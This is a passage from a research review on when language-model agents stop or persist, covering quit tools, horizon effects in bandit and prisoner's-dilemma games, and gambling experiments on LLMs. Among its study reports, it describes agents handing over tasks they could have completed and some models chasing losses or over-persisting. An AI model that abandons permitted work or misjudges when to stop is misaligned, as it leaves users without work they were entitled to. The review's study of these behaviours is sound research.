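Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger Mistral model is more sensitive to exit instructions than the 7-billion-parameter one, but they worded the instructions differently for each model. They told the larger model to exit without delay once the task appeared complete or "no further progress is likely", and the smaller model to exit if it believed the task was finished and needed no further attempts. Only the larger model's instruction clearly covers being stuck, so the wording could explain part of the difference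 in sensitivity.

Stopping early can also be useful when another model can take over. When Mistral-24B stopped early and the stronger Llama 3.1 70B took the remaining steps, success on the household jobs rose by more than 10% within the same 40-step limit. Stopping is a better option for an agent when help is available than when stopping ends the task.

Softer wording does not reliably make models more willing to leave. Ensign and colleagues described leaving as switching to a new interaction because they thought ending the conversation might sound too drastic. When they tested the more drastic wording, the rate of leaving rose for some models and methods and fell for others.

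The stop action must also work as described in the instructions. In the same study, the tool had no real effect, as its description made clear. Qwen2.5-7B still called it up to 15 times in some conversations before it stopped and answered the user. In a bandit task, the harness should end the episode at the first call to the stop action and record the result.

Replies the harness can't parse can also distort a stopping test. If the harness counts such a reply as a stop, a formatting error will look like premature stopping, and if it substitutes a pull, the same error will look like persistence.

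### Telling a model when to stop

A model that can quit a task may not know whether the user would approve of quitting. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested how much the instructions affect whether a model quits. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details. In one, a user asks the agent to send all of their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

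Each model worked under three sets of instructions:

- The baseline did not mention quitting.
- The simple version told the model that it could quit at any time if it wanted to.
- The specified version told the model that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. It also told the model not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or if it could safely find out more.

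A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Quit rate, simple | Quit rate, specified | Safety, baseline | Safety, simple | Safety, specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.02 | 1.47 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
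| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.80 | 1.77 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 35% | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Across all 12 models, the average quit rate was about 11% with the simple instructions and 25% with the specified ones, and safety rose by 0.17 points with the former and 0.39 with the latter. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that merely having the option to quit does not overcome. That conclusion fits GPT-5 and most of the open models better than Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which quit about a third of the tasks when the instructions simply mentioned that they could.

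The models could already end a task in the baseline by giving a final answer, and quitting worked the same way. The experiment therefore shows the effect of mentioning and encouraging an exit rather than of adding one.

The reported trade-off between safety and helpfulness is less convincing. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points with the specified instructions, but the scoring guide gave 2 points out of 3 for quitting to ask for clarification in a risky, ambiguous situation, describing this as "a very helpful action". The tasks were also chosen to be ambiguous and risky, so they rarely tested whether a model would quit when it should have continued.

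Quitting can't explain all of the safety gains either. Qwen3 8B's safety score rose by 0.33 with the simple instructions, although it quit only 3% of the tasks. Even if quitting had raised the score on every one of those tasks from 0 to 3, the average would have risen by only about 0.10. The rest must come from other changes in the model's behaviour or from variation in the simulated tools and the scoring.

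Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, report a larger effect in coding agents facing obstacles they could not remove. They broke the environment in software repair tasks, for example by making the source files read-only. In the basic version, the agent could already end the run and report that it could not verify its repair. The other version added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it for persistent faults the agent could not fix.

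The share of runs that used up the 80-step budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. For Kimi K2.5, it fell by 73 percentage points. In both versions, the agents noticed the obstacle after seven or eight steps on average, but they differed in how they responded to it. The tool and the instructions were added together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Telling the agents explicitly that handing over is acceptable may have mattered as much as the tool.

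Encouraging models to stop can also make them stop too soon. Chen and colleagues could detect this because, besides hopeless tasks, they included temporary faults that cleared after one or two failed calls. In ten of the runs with temporary faults, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task without repairing anything.

Merely allowing a model to stop can have the same effect. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. The agents could stop by answering without searching further. When the prompt allowed answers from memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed their behavior. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but on 55% of the questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real results.

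They also added a rule to the prompt telling the models to answer after five useless results in a row. Of four open models, only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. The models stopped consistently only when the harness enforced the rule by removing every action except answering. Enforcement raised every model's success on failing searches, but it doesn't test whether a model would choose to stop.

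### Why an unused stop action is ambiguous

In a small experiment of 400 runs, one of Google's Gemma models had a tool called "stop_run" while it worked on computer security puzzles. When the model did not know how many steps it had left, it never called the tool or mentioned it in its reasoning. When it did know, it called the tool in about 2% of runs (at most about eight), and only when it had no steps left and the run was about to end anyway.

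The stopping rule suggests a simpler explanation for this than extreme persistence. The model apparently faced no penalty for taking more steps, and it gained nothing by stopping early, so even a tiny chance of solving the puzzle made continuing the better choice. In an earlier experiment without the tool, the same model had solved about two-thirds of its security puzzles, so stopping early would often have meant giving up a success.

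The instructions can create the same problem if they count stopping as failure. A model that expects to score zero whether it quits or runs out of steps gains nothing by quitting early. Deducting points for each step would solve this, and so would scoring an early stop higher than a late failure.

A model may also ignore one way of ending a task because it uses another. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder 30B used the handover tool in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent obstacle. It usually ended the run with the ordinary completion tool instead and reported that the repair was unverified. Even before the handover tool was available, it used up its step budget in fewer than 1% of runs. It was therefore one of the least persistent models, but counting only handover calls would have made it look like one of the most persistent.

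In other cases, the model has good reason to stop but continues anyway. In the search experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right. For the smaller models, answering at that point succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. This comparison is much stronger evidence of over-persistence than a low stopping rate, because Zhang and colleagues measured how often each choice succeeded.

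To check whether the models kept searching because they expected the next search to work, Zhang and colleagues asked them to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. If the estimates reflect what the models expected, mistaken optimism does not explain why they kept searching at the remaining points.

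Over-persistence is easier to detect in a bandit with known payoffs, because the recursion gives the values of continuing and stopping without extra runs. If the model keeps pulling when the continuation value is well below the outside option, it has over-persisted. We need control conditions to tell whether it forgot the stop action, misunderstood it, thought the user would disapprove, or misjudged the arm.

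## Setting the horizon and telling the model about it

In the one-armed game, a player who loses the first pull should stop if ten pulls remain but continue if eleven do. A stopping test can therefore give misleading results if the experimenter doesn't tell the model how long the game will last or hasn't worked out the best choice for that length.

### Why information loses value near the end

What a player learns from a pull is useful only in later pulls. Suppose a player knows that arm A wins a point 60% of the time and has never tried arm B, whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. B wins 50% of the time on average, so trying it gives up an expected 0.1 points compared with A. In the final round, the player has no chance to make up those points. In earlier rounds, the player can go back to A if B loses or stay with B if it wins, since a win raises B's estimated rate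 to 67%.

| Rounds left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from trying B now | −0.100 | −0.067 | −0.017 | +0.033 |

The player should therefore stay with A when three or fewer rounds remain and try B when there are more.

The same reasoning applies to whole strategies. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, divide the regret of greedy-style rules into two parts. One is the cost of trying poorer arms before dropping them, which comes early and doesn't grow with the horizon. The other is the expected loss from settling permanently on a poorer arm, which grows with the number of rounds T:

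$$T\sum_i \delta_i\,P(Q_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's mean and arm i's, and $P(Q_i)$ is the chance of settling on arm i. A 10% chance of settling on an arm that is 0.2 points worse per round loses an average of 2 points over 100 rounds and 20 points over 1,000. If removing that risk takes extra exploration that loses 5 points, exploring more lowers the expected score in the shorter game but raises it in the longer one.

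In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, greedy rules matched or beat Thompson sampling when adjusted slightly to avoid dropping arms too soon. A model that explores little in a short game may therefore be playing well.

### Fixed, hidden and random endings

There are three common ways to set the end of an episode.

| Ending | What the prompt states | Effect on the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and announced | The number of rounds | Exploring becomes less worthwhile as the end approaches |
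| Fixed and hidden | Nothing about the end | Depends on when the player expects the game to end |
| Random | The chance of another round | The same evidence calls for the same choice in every round |

A task is easiest to score when the experimenter tells the model which round is the last, because the experimenter can then work backwards from that round to find the correct policy. Hiding the ending may be more realistic, but it leaves no single correct policy to compare the model with.

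Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had to correct their own work on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Their models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players know which round is last, the standard theory predicts defection throughout. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number.

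The first version of the paper nevertheless compared the models' play with the prediction for a game with a known ending. The models cooperated in roughly 90% of rounds up to the end, which would depart sharply from that prediction if they had known when the game would end. But a player who doesn't know this can have good reason to cooperate, and the corrected version drops the comparison.

With a random ending, the harness decides after each round whether to continue, using a fixed probability q. A reward k rounds ahead then counts only if the game lasts that long, which has probability $q^k$. If $r_k$ is the reward k rounds ahead, the expected total is

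$$r_0+q\,r_1+q^2r_2+q^3r_3+\cdots$$

Continuing the game after each round with probability q is the same as discounting each later reward by a factor of q per round. The expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, is $1/(1-q)$. If q is 0.75, that number is four in round 1, and still four in round 50 if the game gets that far.

The prompt can state the rule for when the game ends in one sentence. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each prompt states a 70% chance of at least one more round.

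Random endings also produce some very short games. At q = 0.75, a quarter of games end after one round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) avoids this by guaranteeing 200 rounds before the 0.75 rule takes effect. But the game then has a countdown again, because the expected number of rounds left falls from 203 at the start to four in round 200.

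Some tests let the model decide how many steps to take. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, has versions with and without a fixed number of steps, because some models submitted too early and others too late.

### Whether the wording or the horizon changes behaviour

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared games with fixed and random endings but the same expected length. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and two versions of Claude, played a prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

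| Ending | Expected rounds | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one round | 1 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Random, 0% chance of another round | 1 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Fixed, two rounds | 2 | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Random, 50% chance | 2 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Fixed, four rounds | 4 | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Random, 75% chance | 4 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The first two rows describe the same one-round game. People played the two versions almost identically, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Nearly all of this difference comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time in the fixed version and 100% in the random one.

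When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose by about ten percentage points, while the models' average rate hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether more rounds are possible but not to how many are likely.

The average is a weak basis for that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 defected almost every time under every rule, while Claude 3.5 cooperated almost every time under the random ones, so half the models had little room to change. Always defecting is also defensible at any horizon if the player expects the opponent to defect. A bandit with known odds avoids this problem because the best choice doesn't depend on guesses about another player.

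Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, report more adaptation in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with a stated 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when this lowered their scores. The models often discussed the horizon in their written reasons.

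But successful strategies multiplied between phases of each tournament, so the mix of opponents could change along with the horizon. Each combination of model tier and ending chance also ran only once. The results show that models can take a stated horizon into account, but they don't show how much of the change in play the horizon caused.

### Showing how much is left

A model may also fail to use a horizon that the prompt mentions only at the start. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. For each message, the harness deducted the time it would take to say aloud.

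GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) when it was told the time limit only at the start, and 97 (32%) when each message also showed the seconds remaining. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, it closed at least 98%.

A bandit's horizon is a number of rounds, so it is more like a turn limit than a time limit. Even so, stating the number of pulls left in every prompt takes almost no effort and removes one possible explanation for a mistake.

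The alternatives to a countdown were less reliable. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest only slightly. Asking models to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closing rate more than the countdown did, but GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with this instruction than with no help.

A countdown may also affect the model's choices by suggesting urgency. A repeated message to act with urgency, with no number in it, led to more deals than the countdown did. In a stopping test, similar wording could push a model to quit, so a plain statement such as "12 pulls remain" is safer. The experimenter should include it from the first round, because a reminder only near the end could act as a hint to stop.

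### Giving up one arm for another

The pursue-or-quit task, in which a player can never return to an abandoned arm, shows the effect of the horizon especially clearly. Each arm is a button, and the player gets a fixed number of presses and can use only one button at a time. Requesting a new button doesn't use up a press, and the new button's win rate is equally likely to be any value.

The calculation resembles the one for a stop action, except that the outside option is a new button. After s successes and f failures on the current button, let p be the estimated chance that the next press succeeds. With n presses left, the best possible player earns on average

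$$V_n(s,f)=\max\Big\{p\,[1+V_{n-1}(s+1,f)]+(1-p)\,V_{n-1}(s,f+1),\ N_n\Big\},\qquad p=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

where $N_n$ is the value of taking a new button with n presses left.

After nine successes and eight failures, the button's estimated success rate is 10/19, or 0.526. With one press left, the player should keep it, because a new button's estimated rate is only 0.5. With two presses left, the player should change, because changing earns 1.083 points on average and keeping the button earns 1.053. The new button is still less likely to succeed on the first press, but if it does, its estimated chance of succeeding on the second rises to two in three.

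The player should give up the button only if enough presses remain, and the table gives the smallest number that is enough. The better the button's record, the larger this number is.

| Successes | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 190 | 19 | 6 |
| 9 | 1,385 | 86 | 27 |

After two successes and one failure, the player should quit if at least 12 presses remain. After nine successes and one failure, the player should quit only if at least 1,385 remain, because finding a better button would take so many presses. The player should always keep a button with no failures and never keep one with at least as many failures as successes.

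Sukhov and colleagues recruited 3,632 people to play with 100 presses each and excluded 242 of them. People almost always kept a button that had never failed, but they held on to poor buttons too long. When a button had two more failures than successes, they kept it about half the time, although the best strategy was to drop it sooner.

The exclusions probably make this over-persistence look milder than it was. The researchers removed people who repeatedly failed a quiz on the rules, but also anyone who had stayed with a button until its failures outnumbered its successes by 20.

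The effect of the horizon is harder to interpret. People quit less often as their presses ran out, which is consistent with the best strategy. But by then many had already settled on good buttons, which would reduce quitting even if they ignored the horizon. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to decisions about buttons with middling records, controlling for successes and failures. The trend reversed: as the end approached, people became slightly more likely to quit a button with the same record.

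In that model, having 50 fewer presses left raised people's odds of quitting by about 36% but lowered the best strategy's odds of quitting by about 92%. The two fits may have covered different sets of decisions, so the difference in direction is more informative than the exact sizes.

Even the reversal may not mean that individual players behaved this way. The analysis covered only buttons with at most five successes and four failures, so a player using such a button late in the game must have changed buttons recently. The late decisions in the analysis therefore came disproportionately from people who changed buttons often. The fitted model did not allow for differences between players, so a general readiness to change buttons could have appeared as an effect of the horizon. Assigning different horizons at random would rule this out.

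### The discovery game

In 2024, Zhang and Zhao's *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* gave language models a related game. The player starts with six crystals of equal value and has ten steps. At each step, the player can either extract points equal to a crystal's value or try to fuse two crystals into a better one. Fusion earns nothing immediately, but with probability p it succeeds and produces a crystal worth w times the more valuable of the two.

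Because a better crystal can pay out at every later step, the player should do all the fusing first and then switch to extraction. Suppose m steps remain and the best crystal is worth v. Extracting at every step earns mv. One more fusion leaves m − 1 steps for extraction but multiplies the crystal's expected value by 1 + p(w − 1). Fusing is therefore worthwhile when

$$m \ge 1+\frac{1}{p(w-1)}$$

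The table shows the best step for switching and the step at which each model most often switched, where step 0 means never fusing. Each percentage is the share of the best possible expected score that a player would earn by switching at that step and always using its most valuable crystal.

| Chance of success | Value multiplier | Best switch | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 9 | 5 (11%) | 5 (11%) |
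| 80% | 1.5 | 7 | 5 (85%) | 6 (95%) |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 6 (95%) | 2 (50%) |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0 | 5 (81%) | 3 (93%) |

Both models stopped exploring too early in the first three versions and too late in the last. GPT-4 seems to have made both errors because it tended to switch about halfway through, whatever the odds. Llama 3.1 responded more to the chance of success than to the multiplier. People erred in the same directions, but 32% switched at the best point in the first version and 18% in the last.

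These results are weak evidence about models in general, and even weaker evidence about current ones. Each model played only seven rounds per version, the prompt included a sample game, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Zhang and Zhao also tried prompts that gave the switching formula and a worked example. Adding explanations for each move brought the models closer to the best switch, but the prompts also told them when to switch. In the first version, the prompt gave the formula's value as 9 instead of 1.625. Its example, which was presented as optimal, began extracting one step too soon, which lowers the expected score by 23%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models could work out the best switch themselves.

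Every game also had ten steps, so the experiment didn't test how the models respond to the horizon. It would be easy to test this by adding a longer game. In the two middle versions, the player should always save the last three steps for extraction, so extending the game from ten steps to twenty moves the best switch from step 7 to step 17. A model that still switched at step 5, or halfway through, would be using the wrong rule.

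### The horizon task

Psychologists designed the horizon task to compare choices made under short and long horizons. It is a two-armed bandit with four forced choices followed by either one or six free ones. The comparison uses only the first free choice, because at that point players with short and long horizons have seen the same amount of evidence.

In some games, the player has seen three payoffs from one machine and one from the other. Players show a sign of directed exploration if they choose the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain. In other games, the player has seen two payoffs from each machine. Here, players show a sign of random exploration if they choose the machine with the lower average more often when six choices remain. People show both effects, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reproduces them in pooled data from 1,392 people.

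*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the task on 35 language models, the newest from 2023, and describes seven well-known ones in detail. Six of these, including GPT-4, earned more than people did, yet most showed little exploration of either kind. With at most six choices, a player can do well by picking the machine with the better average, so high scores are weak evidence that the models used the horizon.

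Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which also partly explains the low random exploration. Directed exploration doesn't require randomness, so its absence is more informative.

### Changing only the horizon

A stopping test would work best if it showed the model the same prewritten record of past results in many separate conversations, changing only the number of pulls left. The prompt can explain that a computer made the earlier choices. Using the same record prevents the problem in the pursue-or-quit data, where the model's own habits determined which records appeared late in the game.

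Two games are better than one, because a long horizon can favour opposite actions:

| Game and record | 3 pulls left | 50 pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| One arm with a stop action, after one loss | Stop | Pull again |
| Pursue or quit, after two successes and one failure | Keep the arm | Take a new arm |

A model that keeps pulling its current arm whenever many pulls remain would be right in the first game and wrong in the second. The two horizons should be far apart, as they are here, because the wrong choice barely reduces the expected reward near the threshold. With 100 independent replies at each horizon, a difference of about 14 percentage points would be at least two standard errors.

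If the model makes the same choice at both horizons for a given record, it may have overlooked the horizon, failed to work out why it matters, or followed a simple rule such as leaving after any loss. Asking the model how many pulls remain would test the first explanation. Giving it the expected value of each action would test the second, since a model that then chooses correctly probably had trouble with the calculation.

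An experimenter who tests only one horizon could mistake a flat response, meaning a failure to use the horizon, for excessive persistence, a tendency to give up, or good judgement. In the one-armed game, the correct choice after one loss is to stop with three pulls left and to pull again with 50 left. A model that always pulls again is therefore too persistent only in the first case, and one that always stops gives up too early only in the second.

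## Gambling experiments in which the model may quit

Casino games make simple stopping tests because every bet loses money on average and the player can leave at any time. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine and an investment game of this kind. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own bets, and most also went bankrupt more often when the prompt asked them to set a target.

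### A slot machine that loses money

Each game starts with $100 and ends when the model stops or runs out of money. A bet wins 30% of the time and then pays back three times the amount bet, so a $10 bet either gains $20 or loses $10. Its average result is 0.3 × $20 − 0.7 × $10 = −$1, a loss of 10%. A player who wants the most money on average should therefore leave before the first bet.

Lee and colleagues compared fixed betting, in which every bet was $10, with variable betting, in which the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. They tested each style with 32 prompts, made by including or omitting each of five additions: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games under each of the 64 combinations, for a total of 3,200 games.

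| Model | Bankruptcy, fixed | Bankruptcy, variable | Bets per game, fixed | Bets per game, variable | Average loss, variable | Fixed-bet games with no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $11 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $7 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $27 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.1 | 27.5 | $52 | 4% |
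| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $60 | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $17 | 10% |

Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable ones. Much of the difference arises simply because larger bets make bankruptcy more likely. A player who starts with $100 and makes ten $10 bets goes bankrupt only by losing all ten, which happens 2.8% of the time, whereas betting the whole $100 at once leads to bankruptcy 70% of the time.

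Bankruptcy is a poor measure of reluctance to stop, because a model can lose everything on its first bet. Gemini went bankrupt in almost half of its variable-bet games, but it made fewer bets per game than it did with fixed bets, and about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came on the first bet. Claude was worse at leaving a losing game, even though it went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini. It made seven times as many bets and lost nearly twice as much money.

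### Giving both styles the same maximum

Variable betting let the model choose its bet and also allowed larger bets. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues ran a further test in which both betting styles had the same maximum. The model had to bet the maximum every round in one version and could bet any amount up to it in the other. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini played 50 games of each version at maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70, with all five additions in the prompt.

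Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7, 37, 22 and 45 percentage points higher at the four maximums when the models chose their bets, even though they bet less per round. With a $70 maximum, for example, GPT-4o-mini bet about $21 on average.

Part of the gap comes from games in which the model quit without betting. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a forced $70 bet, but in all the games where it could choose the amount. The comparison is fairer for Gemini, which bet in every game, whether $70 was the forced bet or the maximum it could choose. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with forced bets, which lasted about three rounds, and in 62% of games with chosen bets, which lasted about six. After a first loss, it bet again 57% of the time when the bet was forced and 98% when it could choose the amount.

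Here the choice of bet does seem to have kept the model playing. The prompt also mattered, since without the five additions two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum.

### Adding one freedom at a time

When bets are variable, a model can choose its first bet, change its bet after each result, and choose from a wider range of amounts. Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B these freedoms one at a time.

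| Rule | Bankruptcy | Games with a bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 61% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 87% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

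The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could revise its bet each round, although the average bet fell slightly. Raising the maximum bet to $100 made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting leads to bankruptcy because it lets the model choose a new bet after a loss.

The rule change clearly kept Llama playing, but under the first rule Llama may have quit to avoid one risky bet rather than from a general tendency to quit. A player who loses a $70 bet has $30 left, and under that rule the harness then bets all of it, so the model had to quit or risk all its remaining money.

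The other results fit this explanation. Llama bet again after 18% of first losses when the bet was about $68 and after 45% when it was about $37. In the main experiment, where the bet was fixed at $10, it bet again after 94%. So Llama can keep playing without being free to revise its bet, and a small next bet may be enough. But the prompts differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would fix the bet at a small share of the current balance, which would keep the next bet small without letting the model choose its size.

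### Betting more after a loss

Loss chasing means raising bets to win back earlier losses. Lee and colleagues took the share of its balance that a model bet and calculated the relative increase in this share in the round after a loss, counting any decrease as zero. After a single loss, the increase was 58% with variable betting and 10% with fixed betting.

The fixed-bet figure shows that the measure can rise without any decision by the model. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of the $90 left after losing it. Larger bets make the effect stronger. A player who loses $25 out of $100 and repeats the bet goes from betting 25% of the balance to 33%, a rise of a third.

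Counting decreases as zero creates a second problem, because a player who varies the bet at random also gets a positive score. With variable betting, the share rose by 28% after a win too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and treat the measure as exposure to risk after a loss rather than pure escalation. Comparing the dollar amounts that a model bets after wins and after losses at the same balance would be more direct.

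The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of loss chasing. A keyword search found more language about recovering losses in five of the six models when betting was variable, and in all six when the prompt asked for a target. But the search can't distinguish a plan to chase losses from a warning against it. In one published example, GPT-4.1-mini mentions raising its bets to recover losses only to point out that this could use up its money.

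### Targets that move

The second game tests whether setting a target changes how a model plays. In each round, the model can stop and keep its remaining money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the first gamble pays 1.8 times the stake with probability 50%, the second pays 3.6 times with probability 25%, and the third pays 9 times with probability 10%. Each loses 10% of the stake on average, so they differ only in how widely the results vary.

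Lee and colleagues used four prompts: a plain one, one that asked the model to set a target, one that told it to maximise its reward, and one that did both. They combined each prompt with two betting styles and four maximum stakes, and ran each combination 50 times, so each model played 1,600 games.

The bankruptcy rate was about 19% without a target and 36% with one. Telling models to maximise reward made almost no difference. The target's effect varied widely between models, with GPT-4o-mini's rate rising from 16% to 50% and Gemma's only from 10.6% to 10.9%. The size of the stake mattered more than the target. With fixed bets, raising the maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 47%.

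The target prompts also made the models more likely to choose the riskiest gamble, though the exact figures for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their replies reached the length limit before stating a decision. In those cases, the harness used the last option mentioned. The rise in bankruptcy also appears in Claude and Gemini, whose replies were complete, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off replies.

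The models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games with a target prompt, counting only targets that a model stated outright. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had $200, twice its starting money, and aimed for at least $500. The rate was close to zero in games without a target prompt, but this comparison is not useful because the models were not asked for a target in those games.

A target can itself be a reason to keep playing, because a model that has $100 and aims for $200 can't reach its target by quitting. The target also gives the model a reason to take more risk. If it stakes $70, winning the safest gamble brings its balance to only $156, while winning either of the others takes it past $200. So some of the extra play and risk could come from following the instruction to set a target and act on it.

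Raising a target after reaching it is harder to explain this way, because a moving target gives the model no stopping point. Lee and colleagues checked for this by counting an increase only if the balance had already reached the old target. The rate of such increases was still higher with a target prompt in all four closed models.

The target prompt also had a large effect on quitting in the slot-machine game. In samples of 50 decisions each, Gemma stopped 64% of the time without the prompt and 6% with it.

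### Predicting bets and changing them

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama and Gemma, meaning the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They trained a statistical model to predict from this activity how much of its balance each language model would bet. In games not used for training, the predictions explained between 7% and 27% of the variation that remained after accounting for the balance and the round. This correlation does not show that the activity caused the bets.

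To test whether this activity affects betting, the researchers calculated how it differed between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity during play raised its bets. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding the pattern that the statistical model had used to predict bets did not change them, so a monitor could detect risky betting from a signal that doesn't control it.

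The intervention may have affected quitting as well as bet size. The minimum bet is $5, so betting as little as 2.8% of the balance requires a balance of about $179 or more. Gemma's average therefore probably includes decisions to stop, counted as bets of zero.

### Whether the models knew they should stop

Only 8 of the 32 slot-machine prompts stated both the payout and the win rate, which the model needed to calculate that bets lose money on average. With the other prompts, the model couldn't have learned this from its results either. Distinguishing an average loss of 10% from breaking even by two standard errors takes about 760 equal bets, and even the most persistent models made fewer than 30 per game. The model's best clue was the prompt's description of the game as being at a casino.

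The payout may also have been unclear. A payout of three times the bet could be read as a profit of that size plus the returned stake. Each bet would then gain 20% on average, and the player would be right to continue. The balances in the game history show which reading is correct, but only after the first win.

In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed, giving both the payout and the win rate lowered the bankruptcy rate slightly, by five to eight percentage points, among prompts with the same number of additions. Across all prompts, bankruptcy was higher when both figures were given, but these prompts also tended to have more additions, and the rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five.

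In a stronger test, the prompt stated that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, this instruction cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of its games, down from 82%, even though it had been told the best choice. This is the clearest case of over-persistence in the study. Gemini and Gemma probably kept playing without the instruction more because they had not worked out that they should stop.

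All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the one with the most extreme results has only 8 billion parameters. Newer models may behave differently. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models play poker. When the experimenters reduced only one player's chips, most models played more cautiously, whereas a player chasing losses would have taken more risks.

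That is encouraging, but the experimenters had set the smaller stack, so the player had no losses of its own to win back. Folding in poker also gives up only the current hand, and the player stays in the game. Repeating the slot machine experiment on current models would be more informative.

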